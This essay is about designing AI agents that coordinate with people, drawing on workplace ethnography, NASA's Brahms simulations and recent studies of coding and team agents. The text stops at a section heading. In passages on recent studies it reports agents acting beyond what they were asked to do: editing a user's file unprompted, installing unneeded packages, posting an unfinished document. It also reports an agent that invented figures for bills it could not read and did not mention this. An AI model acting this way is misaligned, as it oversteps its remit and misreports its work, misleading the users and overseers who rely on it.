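# Designing AI agents to coordinate with people: using field observation and research on teamwork

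## Why agents are designed around how people work together

The design of agents that coordinate with people is a branch of research on human-machine systems. An agent here is software or a robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence from moment-to-moment human direction. Much of the early work concerned aircraft cockpits, control rooms and space missions. Similar questions about coordination now arise for language-model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions and can use tools such as a browser, files or a code editor. In the approach described here, designers first learn how people coordinate, by watching them at work and reading the social science of teamwork, and then build the agent to fit those practices.

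A hypothetical example shows why agents are designed around how people work together. Around 2000, a group that included researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center was working on the Personal Satellite Assistant, a softball-sized flying robot for use inside crewed spacecraft (Bradshaw, Sierhuis and colleagues, 2000). Suppose that such a robot is hovering near an astronaut on a space station when it receives a job at the far end of the module. It computes a clear route and sets off at once, with no light or sound to announce the move. The astronaut, who has just pushed off from the wall to fetch a tool, is weightless and cannot brake or swerve without something to grab, so the robot hits them.

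The robot failed to coordinate with the astronaut, even though an engineer reading its logs might find no fault in its navigation. The route was clear when the software chose it, and the robot followed it. A human crewmate would have looked around, said "coming past you" and waited a second for an answer. Better collision sensors would help, but the astronaut would still not know where the robot was going or how to make it wait.

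Jeffrey Bradshaw, a researcher at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, proposed a general remedy in a 2003 keynote lecture and a 2004 book chapter written with colleagues. He proposed that designers should write explicit rules, which he calls policies, for how an agent deals with people, and should base them on careful observation of work practice and on current social science. Good rules would help people and agents coordinate naturally and effectively. They would also help agents give the right amount and form of feedback, behave predictably enough, and respond to human control. In the cabin, one rule might require the robot to signal before it moves, and another might require it to stop when a crew member tells it to.

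The case for this design proposal depends on whether observation reveals things that common sense misses, and on whether bad coordination does real harm to the work. Both are open to doubt. A sensible engineer could write the rule "signal before moving" without watching astronauts, and people might come to accept a useful agent even if it coordinates badly.

### Technical control and social reassurance

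Bradshaw took the frame of the argument almost word for word from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman (1997) predicted that the main difficulties with agents would be social. For people to accept agents, engineers would have to devise a computational structure that guarantees everything is technically under control, and reassure users that all is working according to plan. For the first requirement, Bradshaw proposed enforceable policies, which people can keep adjusting, to set the bounds of an agent's autonomy. For the second, Bradshaw proposed rules drawn from the study of real work to make the agent's dealings with people go smoothly.

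Norman wrote that, to feel reassured, users need to be able to find out what an agent has done on their behalf. They need to know that private matters stay private and that the agent will not take expensive or unwanted actions without explicit permission. They should also be able to trace the sequence of actions and undo any they think unwarranted. "We don't yet know how to do this," Norman added. Undoing an action is especially hard once the agent acts outside the user's own computer, since nobody can unsend a message that a customer has already read.

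Designing for reassurance, or what Norman calls the *feeling* of control, is risky because people can feel in control when they are not. A progress display could reassure an agent's owner while the agent deletes the wrong files. Norman thought people's lack of confidence in automation was justified by its record, and he warned that a human face or fluent speech leads people to expect an understanding that the system does not have. He proposed giving people an accurate picture of what the agent can do and is doing. On this reading, reassurance has to rest on evidence about the agent, and it is justified only as far as the technical control behind it works.

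### Written procedures and actual work

People will find an agent's behaviour reassuring only if it makes sense within the work they are doing. Manuals are the easiest way to learn about that work, but they leave out the informal help, workarounds and talk that are part of work practice, which is what people actually do to get work done. For example, a procedure might tell an astronaut to take a cable from a certain locker, but the astronaut may also need to remember that the last crew moved it, or know whom to ask.

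The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the best-known argument that longer procedures cannot close the gap. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a report she wrote at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, attacked the view, then standard in artificial intelligence, that a plan in a person's head directs what the person does. The report became a widely read book in 1987.

The central case in Suchman's book was a photocopier. Xerox had advertised a large new model with the promise that users need only press the green button, and customers complained that it was too complicated. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the book's 2007 second edition, Suchman recalls that she persuaded colleagues to install one of the machines and filmed co-workers trying to use it. The colleagues then built a computer-based "expert" adviser for the copier, based on the planning model, with goals and plans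 encoded in the software. Suchman filmed a second series of people struggling with that version. The people she filmed included some eminent computer scientists.

According to the analysis, the trouble arose because the machine could detect only those user actions that changed its own state, such as pressing a button or closing a cover. It could not detect puzzled remarks, hesitations or the rereading of an instruction. So when a user misunderstood a step but happened to press a button that fitted the expected sequence, the adviser went on to the next instruction, whereas a person standing beside the copier would have noticed the misunderstanding.

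Suchman draws the general point from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of European and Trukese navigators. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, the navigator first alters the plan and then responds. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with an objective but no charted course, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course. Suchman argues that all action, including the European navigator's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. Even someone with a plan must work out, moment by moment, how to carry it out in the circumstances.

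On this account, plans are resources that people use to think ahead, to talk about what they are doing and to explain it afterwards, but they do not determine the course of action. Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions*, compares a plan to a map. The mapmaker can leave out most of the detail without making the map less useful, because the traveller will also see the terrain.

Suchman argues that a designer cannot write out everything a procedure takes for granted, even to help a machine that cannot see its surroundings. She cites an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel set his students. They had to write down a simple conversation on the left of a page and what the speakers had understood by it on the right. The more accuracy and clarity Garfinkel demanded, the longer the right-hand column grew, because every explanation brought in something new that needed explaining. The students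 eventually gave up and called the task impossible.

The psychologists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon disputed this argument in 1993, replying that programs that represent the world in symbols can also respond to changing circumstances, provided they keep taking in new information. Language-model agents lend this reply some support, since they can revise a plan after every step. But an agent that works through files and messages still has the copier's other problem, because it can respond only to what appears in them, and people do a good deal of their coordination by talking in person.

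Suchman likens the copier study to an uncontrolled laboratory inquiry and describes it as a study of people following instructions, not of ordinary work under way. It is strong evidence that instructions need interpreting, but much weaker evidence about how teams divide and join their work. Designers can still learn from it that the manual is a poor specification of the job. A worker's own account given afterwards is a poor specification too, because people reconstructing what they did tend to tidy it into something like a plan.

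### Autonomy and responsibility

If no plan settles everything in advance, someone has to decide the rest on the spot, which raises the question of how much the agent should decide. The word "autonomy" tends to blur this question because it has two meanings. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, which is what an agent can do without help, from self-directedness, which is what it is allowed or required to do on its own. The flying robot may be able to cross the sleeping quarters at night even if the crew forbids it. A language-model agent may be able to send an email but have permission only to draft one.

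An agent's self-sufficiency (what it can do without help) can be greater or less than its self-directedness (what it is allowed to do without approval). If it is capable of more than it is allowed to do, it will waste people's time with requests for approval. It is a hazard when people have given it decisions that it will get wrong. Engineers can raise an agent's self-sufficiency by improving it, but people grant its self-directedness, and improving the agent does not by itself settle how much they should grant.

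Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, offered a principle for settling it. His premise is that people are responsible for the outcomes of human-machine systems. If so, they must be in command of those systems, with full authority and with the means to intervene constructively. Billings derives a series of requirements from this:

- People must be actively involved in the process. An operator who has had no part in it will not understand the problem when the machine fails, and will be unable to step back in.
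- They must have adequate information about what is going on.
- They must be able to monitor the machine, and its behaviour must therefore be predictable, since nobody can spot a departure from the normal without knowing what to expect.
- The machine must also be able to monitor the people.
- Each party must know what the others intend.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of giving pilots the responsibility that Billings describes without the information that should come with it. Before the first of the aircraft's two fatal crashes, in 2018, the pilots' manual did not explain the software that pushed the nose down when a single faulty sensor gave a false reading.

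Experiments have found that when automated support is reliable, joint performance rises with the degree of automation, and a person who steps in may only add delay and error. The case for keeping people involved therefore depends on the machine sometimes failing in ways a person could correct, which will be true of some jobs but not others. Holding the operator responsible is also partly a choice, since a society could hold the manufacturer responsible instead. But as long as operators have to answer for the result, it seems unfair to deny them the means to affect it.

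### The substitution myth

David Woods and other researchers on automation use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. This belief is behind a more radical reply, that all this coordination is a passing inconvenience because an agent good enough to take over the whole task would leave nothing to coordinate. The 2004 chapter contrasts the benefits that designers promise with the effects that researchers have observed. Four of its contrasts are roughly as follows.

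| Promised benefit | Observed effect |
| --- | --- |
| The machine takes work off people's hands | People get new kinds of mental work, often at the wrong times |
| People need to know less | People need new knowledge and skills |
| The machine works autonomously | Success depends on how well the machine works with people |
| There are fewer human errors | People and machines both make mistakes, and breakdowns in coordination between them cause new ones |

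The standard example of automation creating work at the wrong time comes from airline cockpits. A flight computer saves pilots effort during the cruise, when they have little to do. But if air traffic control changes the runway late in the descent, they may have to reprogram the computer just when they most need to look out of the window. Similarly, a programmer who gives a task to a language-model agent has less code to write but more to review, and did not follow the steps that led to it.

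The contrasts don't measure how large the effects are or show that automation makes work worse overall. Substitution sometimes works. Norman points out that cars now control the choke and the spark advance, which drivers once had to manage themselves, and that most people are delighted to forget about them. I think the difference is how many connections a task has to everything else people are doing. Hardly anything else in driving depends on the driver operating the choke by hand. The flying robot shares a narrow cabin with people who are moving about and have plans of their own, so improving its navigation leaves most of the problem unsolved.

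More capable agents will presumably take over more of the tasks that have few ties to the work around them, and do so cleanly. For other tasks, the roboticist Robin Murphy has proposed a law that any deployment of robots will be less autonomous than its designers intended, and will leave too few ways for the robots to coordinate with the people who have to deal with the problem. Designers who expect full autonomy have little reason to build in ways to coordinate. To find out which ties a task has, designers need to look at the work around it as well as the task itself.

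## Observing how people actually do the work

Field observation means studying work where it happens, by watching, recording and interviewing the people who do it. Its most developed form is ethnography, which began with anthropologists living among the people they studied. Researchers later used it in offices, cockpits and control rooms. Designers of agents use it for a fairly narrow purpose, to find where one person's work depends on another's and what people do there that isn't in any manual.

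### How a field study proceeds

The observer first has to decide where to look. Coordination involves at least two people, so the observer has to watch the person whose task the agent will take over, whoever supplies that person with work, and whoever receives the results. Handovers and breakdowns are especially useful to watch, because people then have to say aloud what they usually leave unsaid. Where to look also depends on the agent's intended role. The interviews in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) covered some AI systems that assist workers and others that make decisions which the workers then have to explain. For the second kind, the observer has to watch the explaining as well as the moment of decision.

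Access often limits a study more than the choice of method. Employers have secrets, and workers may reasonably fear a stranger taking notes on how they work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, found it hard to recruit experienced developers who were free to share work on screen. They recruited 13, five of whom showed projects from outside their jobs. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, had a different problem because their own company had built the agent they were studying. The interviewers promised participants that the agent's developers would see only findings and anonymised quotations.

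In the workplace, the observer tries to see ordinary days as well as bad ones, and notes who speaks to whom, who looks at what, and what interrupts them. Video and screen recordings let researchers replay a moment, but don't show what the person was thinking. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which followed ten developers working with a coding agent, gives an example. The time a window spends in front may overstate attention to the agent and understate reading, because a developer may leave a window open while looking elsewhere, or read without touching the mouse.

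Logs cover far more work than any observer can. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, and cites an earlier analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. A designer can't tell from that figure alone what went wrong, or whether anything did, because some developers may have thrown out bad code while others may have been trying out an idea they never meant to keep. A log that the agent itself produces is also not a neutral account of its actions. For that reason, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, who describe a kind of flight recorder they are developing for robots in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, insist that investigators should read its output alongside the testimony of human witnesses.

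Interviews work best after observation, when the researcher can ask about a particular moment ("why did you walk over to her desk just then?") rather than how the job is done in general. The researcher then compares the written plan with the observation record, item by item, and asks whether each difference was a slip, a habit or a sensible adaptation.

Finally, the workers check the account. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) used a version of this step in *The Work Behind Delegation*. They watched 19 developers supervise coding agents on the developers' own projects, then asked each one to draw a diagram of what they had just done and explain it. The researchers used their observations and the developers' spoken comments to clear up ambiguities in the drawings and fill in missing steps.

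Each kind of evidence has its own blind spots:

| Source | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manuals, plans and schedules | What the organisation expects, and when | Workarounds, favours, changes of order |
| Watching in person | Glances, gestures, who goes to whom | Reasons, rare events, work done elsewhere |
| Video and screen recordings | Exact timing | Thought, attention, anything off camera |
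| Logs | Large numbers of sessions | Talk, hesitation, work outside the system |
| Interviews and debriefings | Reasons, history, rare events | Habits that people no longer notice |
| Surveys | How common an opinion is | What people do, as opposed to what they report |

### A day on the space station

NASA researchers wanted to know how space station crews spent their time, partly because of the Personal Satellite Assistant, a small flying robot. Its designers wanted it to sense gas, temperature and fire, carry video calls, display procedures and keep track of supplies. Crew time could cost hundreds of dollars a minute per astronaut, so even small savings mattered. Bradshaw and colleagues planned to base the robot's behaviour on interviews with crews and observation of their work.

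Ethnographers could not go into orbit, so for *Agent Based Modeling of Collaboration and Work Practices*, Acquisti, Sierhuis and colleagues studied manuals, procedures, flight rules, daily plans, ship logs, debriefings and especially videos of the crew. They checked their reading of this material in interviews with astronauts, astronaut trainers and flight controllers, then used the results to build a simulation in a language called Brahms.

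They modelled 7 May 2001, when the station's second resident crew, a commander and two flight engineers, was on board. They chose that day partly because there was so much data about it. The plan for the day starts with an inspection at 06:00 and ends with dinner at 19:30. It allows 50 minutes for breakfast, at least two hours of exercise for each crew member, and half an hour for the commander to replace a part of the toilet.

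Preparation for such a day began years earlier, and so many activities depended on each other that the planners' main rule was "Thou shalt not replan." With a few exceptions, if the crew could not do an activity in its slot, they dropped it and the planners rescheduled it for a later date. If a job overran by twenty minutes, the crew could therefore miss an experiment planned for that week.

Acquisti and colleagues sorted the crew's activities into four groups by whether they were scheduled and whether they recurred from day to day. Meals, exercise and the daily planning conference with the ground were scheduled and recurrent. Experiments and the toilet repair were scheduled but specific to the day. Going to the toilet and writing personal email were recurrent but unscheduled. Emergencies, unexpected repairs and the "job jar", a stock of odd tasks the crew could do when they liked, were neither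 scheduled nor recurrent. An agent that had only the official plan would have no information about the unscheduled activities, including the emergencies in which it might be most useful.

The comparison of plans with logs, debriefings and interviews turned up differences that had little to do with bad estimates of how long things take. Some of them were these:

| What the plan assumed | What crews did | Reason |
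| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk between modules over the internal audio system | Moved to the other module and talked face to face | Noise on the audio system |
| Consult the procedure in an emergency | Relied on training and memory | Procedures unclear or hard to reach |
| Take tools from the place the procedure gives | Had to search for them | Unreliable inventory |
| Scan items with a bar-code reader | Rarely used it | Unreliable inventory |
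| Upload exercise and medical data after each session | Uploaded it rarely | Shared equipment not always free |

The problems in the two inventory rows probably reinforce each other. Crew members who don't trust the inventory have little reason to scan things, and the less they scan, the less trustworthy it becomes. You wouldn't see that loop by looking at any single step in a procedure. Small habits also have consequences. For example, an astronaut who prefers paper to a laptop has to go to the printer, which may be empty.

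Bradshaw's group took ideas for the robot from the study of onboard life. Tools went missing, and a crew member could be occupied just holding a flashlight for a colleague. A free-flying robot could hold the light, and it could read inventory tags as it moved around, keeping the records current without anyone scanning items.

The group also noticed that the crew did some of their coordinating at breakfast, which is harder to design for. In the scenario that Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in 2000, before the study, the robot wakes an astronaut and gives her a private video briefing while she washes and eats. If the crew use that meal to plan the day together, the briefing distracts her from the conversation, but a robot that stays away may start the day with an outdated plan.

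The audio finding also complicates the early design, because Bradshaw and colleagues expected crews to control the robot hands-free and called speech understanding essential. If background noise in the modules was part of the reason crew members travelled to talk, the robot might not pick up their speech either.

These findings are plausible and specific, but there is little evidence behind them. The table of discrepancies has no frequencies, so a designer can't tell whether crews lost ten minutes a week looking for tools or an hour a day. The second crew had already reported that planned durations were much more accurate than on the first expedition, which suggests that some of the mismatch was an early problem that was already easing. Logs could also hide problems, because crews sometimes gave up personal time to finish a job. And the robot never flew, so nobody could watch a crew use it.

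### Overhearing and glancing in a control room

In *Collaboration and Control* (1992), the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff analysed video recordings and field notes from a line control room on the London Underground. Written records would have revealed little of what they found. The controller, who managed the trains, and the information assistant sitting nearby, who made announcements to passengers, had formally separate jobs.

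In one episode, the controller called a driver and asked for the train to wait a couple of minutes at a station because a gap had opened behind it. The assistant overheard the call and soon told passengers about the gap and when to expect the next train, though nobody had passed on a message or asked for an announcement.

The controllers made this easier by often talking through their changes aloud, apparently to themselves, when they reworked the timetable after a disruption. Colleagues picked out the changes that affected them. Staff also paid some attention to each other, so that they could tell when someone was too busy to interrupt.

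Suppose a software agent took over the rescheduling. It might find better timetables than the controller and send them straight to the drivers. The assistant would then hear nothing, and passengers would learn about the gap late or not at all, even though every instruction the agent sent was correct. A designer who had read only the controller's job description would have no reason to expect this, because it didn't list informing the assistant as a duty.

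Having the agent send the assistant a message helps, but the agent then has to predict who needs what information. A controller who mutters about a train doesn't have to predict this, because the listeners decide for themselves what is useful and can easily ignore the rest. If the agent guesses too narrowly, people miss things, and if it sends everything to everyone, it interrupts them all day. A shared display that people can take in at a glance is closer to what the control room had, though only for people who can see it.

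Heath and Luff described a few people who worked in one room and shared a view of the line. Teams spread across cities either never had this way of following each other's work or have rebuilt part of it in group chats, where colleagues can read conversations not addressed to them.

### Watching people work with language-model agents

Recent observational studies of language-model agents mostly cover software development, partly because programmers adopted agents early and do much of their work on a screen they can share. Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers for 45 minutes each as they worked on tasks they had chosen, interviewed each for half an hour, and surveyed 99 others. All 13 kept control of the design, the implementation or both. Two had used an agent to help write plans of about 70 steps, but never let it carry out more than six steps at a time. The median developer asked for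 fewer than two steps per prompt.

One of the 13 participants was editing a file when the agent changed the same file without being told to. "Well, that's not nice," he said. A human colleague at the next desk would have seen him typing. It would be hard to learn about this problem from a survey question on the agent's accuracy, since the edit itself may have been good. Eight of the 13 said agents might do more than people asked, such as creating extra files or installing unnecessary packages.

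By the summer of 2026, practice had changed. Park and colleagues started from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's standard account of how people supervise automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. The work of the 19 developers they observed only partly matched this account. Several described a separate stage of waiting, during which they left the agent alone and planned another job, supervised a second agent or watched YouTube. Reviewing the finished work had also become a separate stage. In online discussions the researchers analysed, some developers reported that a good enough plan let agents run for days without interruption.

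The waiting matters to designers because a status display works only when someone is looking at it. An agent that runs into trouble while its supervisor is elsewhere has to get that person's attention, and the person has to work out what has happened since they left. Developers also do much of their supervising before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed the result.

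Qadri and colleagues' study is closer to Heath and Luff's subject because it concerns an agent inside a team. The researchers' company placed an agent in the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams over five months, and the agent could act without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of those teams, choosing some who liked the agent and some who did not.

The agent could, in effect, overhear everything in the chat, and people did find uses for that. It summarised threads, and it nudged two people who were monopolising a 1,500-person channel into a side conversation. But it often misjudged what the things it overheard called for:

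- It treated every file in a shared folder as current. One morning developers arrived to a pile of comments reporting "errors" that were only differences between successive versions of a document.
- When a participant told colleagues that a poster was going well and that she or he couldn't wait to show it to them, the agent posted the link. The poster was unfinished.
- It took a lively debate for a conflict and offered to schedule a meeting. One participant pointed out that this forced colleagues to turn down a meeting with each other that neither had wanted.
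- It tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs.

The assistant on the Underground also acted on overheard talk without instructions. This was helpful because the assistant knew what a gap in the service meant for passengers and whose job it was to tell them. The agent had access to the conversation but lacked the equivalent knowledge of the team, and it could not tell from its permission to open a file whether the owner was ready to share it. People adapted by moving sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to places where the agent could not read them. That protects them, but the agent's information about the team becomes less complete as people learn to distrust it.

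These accounts all come from one technology company, and because they were gathered in interviews, they probably overrepresent memorable annoyances. But unlike a satisfaction score, they are detailed enough to turn into test cases.

In a more controlled study, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 workers, three for each of 16 set tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. They recorded every keystroke and mouse action, along with screenshots. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks. Software then divided the human and agent recordings into steps and labelled each step with its apparent goal, so that the researchers could match the workers' steps with the agents'.

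On this comparison, people and agents shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. At the next, finer level, agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps that people did by programming but only 7.1% of those they did by other means, because the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos. So designers could conclude either that agents work as people do or that they work differently, depending on how finely they divide the recording. The finer level is the one that matters if a person has to take over halfway through, because someone who makes slides by dragging boxes around may not be able to continue a half-finished script.

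The agents took about 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but they succeeded less often and sometimes covered up their failures. One agent that could not read scanned bills invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues found such failures hard to catch from the labelled steps because these tended to repeat the user's instruction even when the agent had done something else. Comparing the plan with practice is therefore as necessary for agents as for astronauts, and the comparison has to use what the agent did, since a summary may only restate the plan. The study used 2025 models, so its success rates are out of date. It also had people work alone on assigned tasks, so it provides little evidence about how a team would cope with the same agents.

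Surveys add breadth to field observation. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs, and asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement the same tasks required. Workers welcomed automation for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, but on 47.5% of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought technically necessary. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents what they would need before granting an agent more autonomy. Most wanted reliability, and more than half also wanted autonomy that was bounded, observable and reversible, which is close to what Norman predicted in 1997.

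Shao and colleagues took their survey's tasks from a government list of occupational duties, so the survey, like any written job description, misses informal practices such as letting a colleague overhear a phone call. They also warn that workers worried about their jobs may not have answered frankly.

### How far to trust the method

Thirteen developers or three astronauts is a small sample, but observation is usually defended as a way to discover what kinds of coordination exist, and a single clear case can do that. One crew that travels between modules to talk is enough to show that a designer cannot assume people use the audio system. To learn how often crews avoid it, a designer needs logs or a survey. Researchers often stop when new sessions bring nothing new, as Park and colleagues did after 19 developers, but that only shows they had seen the full variety among the kind of people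 they recruited, who in that study were all regular users of coding agents.

Huang and colleagues' title makes a claim about professional developers in general, so the sample size matters more here, as does the effect of being watched. Developers who know that two researchers are looking at their screen have good reason to read the agent's code carefully, and careful control is what the study found. The survey agrees with the observations, but people may flatter themselves in surveys too. It is somewhat reassuring that Park's participants admitted to watching videos while the agent worked, and that strangers on public forums described similar habits with no researcher present. Long studies handle the problem better, because people with trains to run might perform for a camera for 45 minutes but cannot do it all day.

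A more serious difficulty is that a new tool changes the practice that the designer observed. Researchers on automation call this the envisioned world problem, because the designer studies today's work to build something for a workplace that doesn't exist yet. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, the workflows of people who used AI for a single step matched those of unaided workers at 76.8%, compared with an 84.0% match among the unaided workers themselves. When people handed over the whole task, the match fell to 40.3%, and they spent much of their time reviewing and debugging. The workers chose how to use AI, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. Still, existing practice seems to be a reasonable guide for designing an agent that takes over one step, but a poor guide if the agent will do the whole task.

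The natural response is to keep observing after the agent arrives. Qadri and colleagues treated their agent as a probe, a working system installed mainly to see what people do with it. *Working Through Representation* (2026) followed experienced agent users through three months with a new shared workspace, with weekly group discussions and seven exit interviews. The workspace's developers changed it during the study in response to user feedback, which is good for the design but makes it hard to tell whether the people or the tool had changed. Models also change faster than anyone can publish, so findings about which tasks an agent can handle become outdated within months. Findings about what colleagues need to know from each other should last longer, though nobody has yet followed a team with agents for long enough to be sure.

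In *Implications for Design* (2006), Paul Dourish, a computer scientist who has worked closely with ethnographers, complained that reviewers in human-computer interaction expected every ethnographic study to end with recommendations for designers. He argued that this expectation treats ethnographers as collectors of requirements and discards their analysis, which is the valuable part. It also assumes that the right response to whatever a study finds is new technology.

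The objection applies to Bradshaw's proposal, which asks designers to turn observation into explicit rules. A list of rules might reduce Heath and Luff's control room study to "the agent should announce its actions." The agent in Qadri's study did make its activity visible, in comments, emoji reactions and messages, and people found much of it a nuisance. The controller's muttering worked because colleagues could use it or ignore it without having to respond, and the rule leaves that out.

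Designers can fairly answer that they have to make decisions, and that engineers need more than an analysis to build from. Dourish did not claim that ethnography is useless for design, and his point is compatible with writing rules as long as each rule is recorded with the case that prompted it and the reason it worked there. Then, when the setting changes, someone can check whether the reason still holds. His other point, that the work may not call for an agent, is harder to accept for a team selling one. For example, if astronauts are moving between modules because the audio system is noisy, the best thing to build may be a quieter audio system.

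## Simulating the work and building the agent from the simulation

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center simulated how work would go with a software agent involved. They turned their observations into a computer model of the workplace, checked it with the people who worked there and added the agent. Then they converted the simulated agent into real software. They used Brahms, the language in which Acquisti and colleagues modelled a day on the space station.

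*Workflow Agents vs. Expert Systems* (Clancey, Sierhuis and Seah, 2008) traces Brahms to NYNEX, a telephone company in New York. In the early 1990s its researchers had built an expert system (a program that applies rules collected from specialists) but could not get it into use. The company hired an anthropologist to study how line workers in Manhattan did their jobs, and her team tried to model what she found with a commercial tool for business processes. The tool could show an order moving from sales to installation, but it had no good way to show three people testing a circuit together from different parts of Manhattan, or someone dropping a task to answer the phone. NYNEX and the Institute for Research on Learning developed Brahms to represent such activities, and the work moved to NASA in 1998.

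### How Brahms represents work

In Brahms, an "agent" can be a simulated person, robot or program. Agents inherit behaviour from the groups they belong to, so a modeller can write down once what all flight controllers do and then add the habits of a particular controller.

The language separates facts, which are true in the simulated world, from beliefs, which are what an agent has stored about that world. In *Modeling and Simulation for Mission Operations Work System Design*, Sierhuis, Clancey and colleagues give the example of a white car that one agent believes is green and another believes is blue. People in the model act on their beliefs, even when these are wrong or out of date.

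Everything an agent does is an activity, including eating lunch or waiting. Two kinds of rule control its behaviour. A workframe starts activities when the agent holds certain beliefs, and it takes simulated time. A thoughtframe draws a conclusion from beliefs the agent holds, without taking simulated time.

Sierhuis and colleagues print a short workframe for someone who processes customer orders. In plain words it reads: "For each order that I believe is assigned to me, work on that order, which takes between one and three hours." Suppose that a clerk in the model has this workframe, and that three orders have come in by fax overnight. A run might go like this:

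1. At 9:00 the clerk is at her desk. The three orders are facts, but she has no beliefs about them, so the workframe does not start.
2. At 9:05 she walks over to the fax machine and sees two of the orders. The third has slipped behind the machine. She now has beliefs about two orders.
3. A thoughtframe says that any order arriving on her machine is assigned to her. She draws that conclusion for both orders, and the clock does not move.
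4. At 9:10 she is back at her desk. Brahms makes one copy of the workframe for each order she knows about and starts one of them. It draws a duration at random from the permitted range, say 90 minutes.
5. At 9:50 the phone rings. Answering it has a higher priority, so Brahms suspends the order for the ten minutes of the call.
6. At 10:00 she resumes with 50 minutes left, finishes at 10:50 and starts the other order.

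The third order stays behind the machine until someone finds it or the customer complains. A flowchart of the same office would show an arrow from "order received" to "process order", perhaps with an average time, but would leave out the walk to the machine, the missing page and the phone call. In the simulation, the delay results from where things are and what the clerk is doing at the time.

When two agents talk, one passes beliefs to the other. They can do this face to face only if they are in the same location. Otherwise the modeller has to give them a telephone, a radio or email, and specify who uses which. An agent's current activity also affects what it notices, so a simulated controller busy with a call may miss a message on the screen.

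In *Multiagent Work Practice Simulation*, Clancey and Sierhuis used Brahms to plan Victoria, a proposed mission to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The rover would have to drive into a crater that never gets sunlight and get out before its battery ran down. In the simulation, driving 900 metres and drilling one small sample used almost a third of the available energy. Some of that energy kept the rover warm and its computers running while scientists on Earth studied the data and chose the next command. A model of the rover alone would leave out this energy use, because it depends on how quickly people in California pass results to each other. Because the Victoria teams did not exist yet, the modellers had to represent each team as a single agent and guess how fast it would work.

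Clancey and Sierhuis describe the Brahms model as a "pale reflection" of what they understood about the work. Its simulated people exchange beliefs without using words, and they don't forget, get tired or bored, or learn a job by watching a colleague. None of the simulations built by then covered more than a few hours. The model can show the consequences of what the observers wrote down, but the simulated workers will lack any habit the observers missed.

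### Revising the design in the desert

During the Apollo landings, a person in Houston kept track of the astronauts' route, schedule and samples while they walked on the Moon. Nobody on Earth could do this for a crew on Mars, because radio signals take too long to arrive. The Mobile Agents project set out to give part of the job to software running on the crew's backpacks and vehicles, a robot, and a computer in the habitat.

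Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues explain in *Advantages of Brahms for Specifying and Implementing a Multiagent Human-Robotic Exploration System* that the team first built a single Brahms model of the whole system. It included simulated astronauts, a simulated robot, a simulated speech system and "personal agents", the software that would handle each astronaut's requests. For the field tests, the team replaced the simulated people and devices with real ones and kept the personal agents unchanged. When an astronaut asked the robot to "take a picture of me", the personal agent worked out whom "me" referred to and which command the robot needed. The robot took the picture, its own agent stored it with a record of the circumstances, and the speech system told the astronaut it was done.

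The team tried this at Ames in April 2002 with a simulated robot, at Johnson Space Center in May with a real one, and in the Arizona desert in September. In Arizona one person wore a pressurised spacesuit with medical sensors inside. The suit needed special microphones and connections, and the team often had to schedule work around the needs of the person wearing it, so they tested complicated links before the simple ones worked. They decided to leave the suit out next time. The wireless network also kept failing, and the software needed ways to handle the failures.

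In April 2003 the project moved to a mock Mars habitat in Utah, where geologists played the astronauts. Clancey, Sierhuis and colleagues report in *Mobile Agents* that the team spent nearly five of the 11 working days changing and testing its models indoors. Every scenario required a satellite positioning signal before the astronaut could give the first voice command, but the receivers did not work inside the habitat. No part of the system would start until all the computers were running, which made it hard to test one part at a time. During the test the team also added spoken confirmations that had not been in the original design. For example, the software asked whether the astronaut wanted to start checking equipment. Clancey and colleagues found these confirmations highly beneficial.

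The most ambitious trial took place in a canyon five kilometres from the habitat. The team needed nearly two days to set up the communications for a walk of about an hour and a half. The geologists refused to climb down a drop of about a metre and went around it, which changed the plan. The robot could not follow them into the canyon, so someone had to steer it along the ledge by remote control. The backpacks lost contact with the habitat at the head of the canyon, as the team had expected, and the software held messages until the connection returned.

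Clancey and colleagues call this way of working "empirical requirements analysis", in which designers discover what a system needs by having people use it for realistic work. The Utah test is good evidence that a simulation can't replace this. A more complete simulation would have revealed some of the faults, but the team lacked the time and money to run one. Even then, a modeller would have to know about a ledge, and how geologists felt about it, before modelling either.

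The team also concluded that a shared simulation had sped up cooperation between the institutions building the parts. That is plausible, but the team had no similar project without a simulation for comparison. The Mars exploration was only partly realistic. The geologists carried scripts listing the commands to test, and one of the more natural moments was when a geologist recorded a voice note that was not in the script.

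### From observing flight controllers to replacing their work

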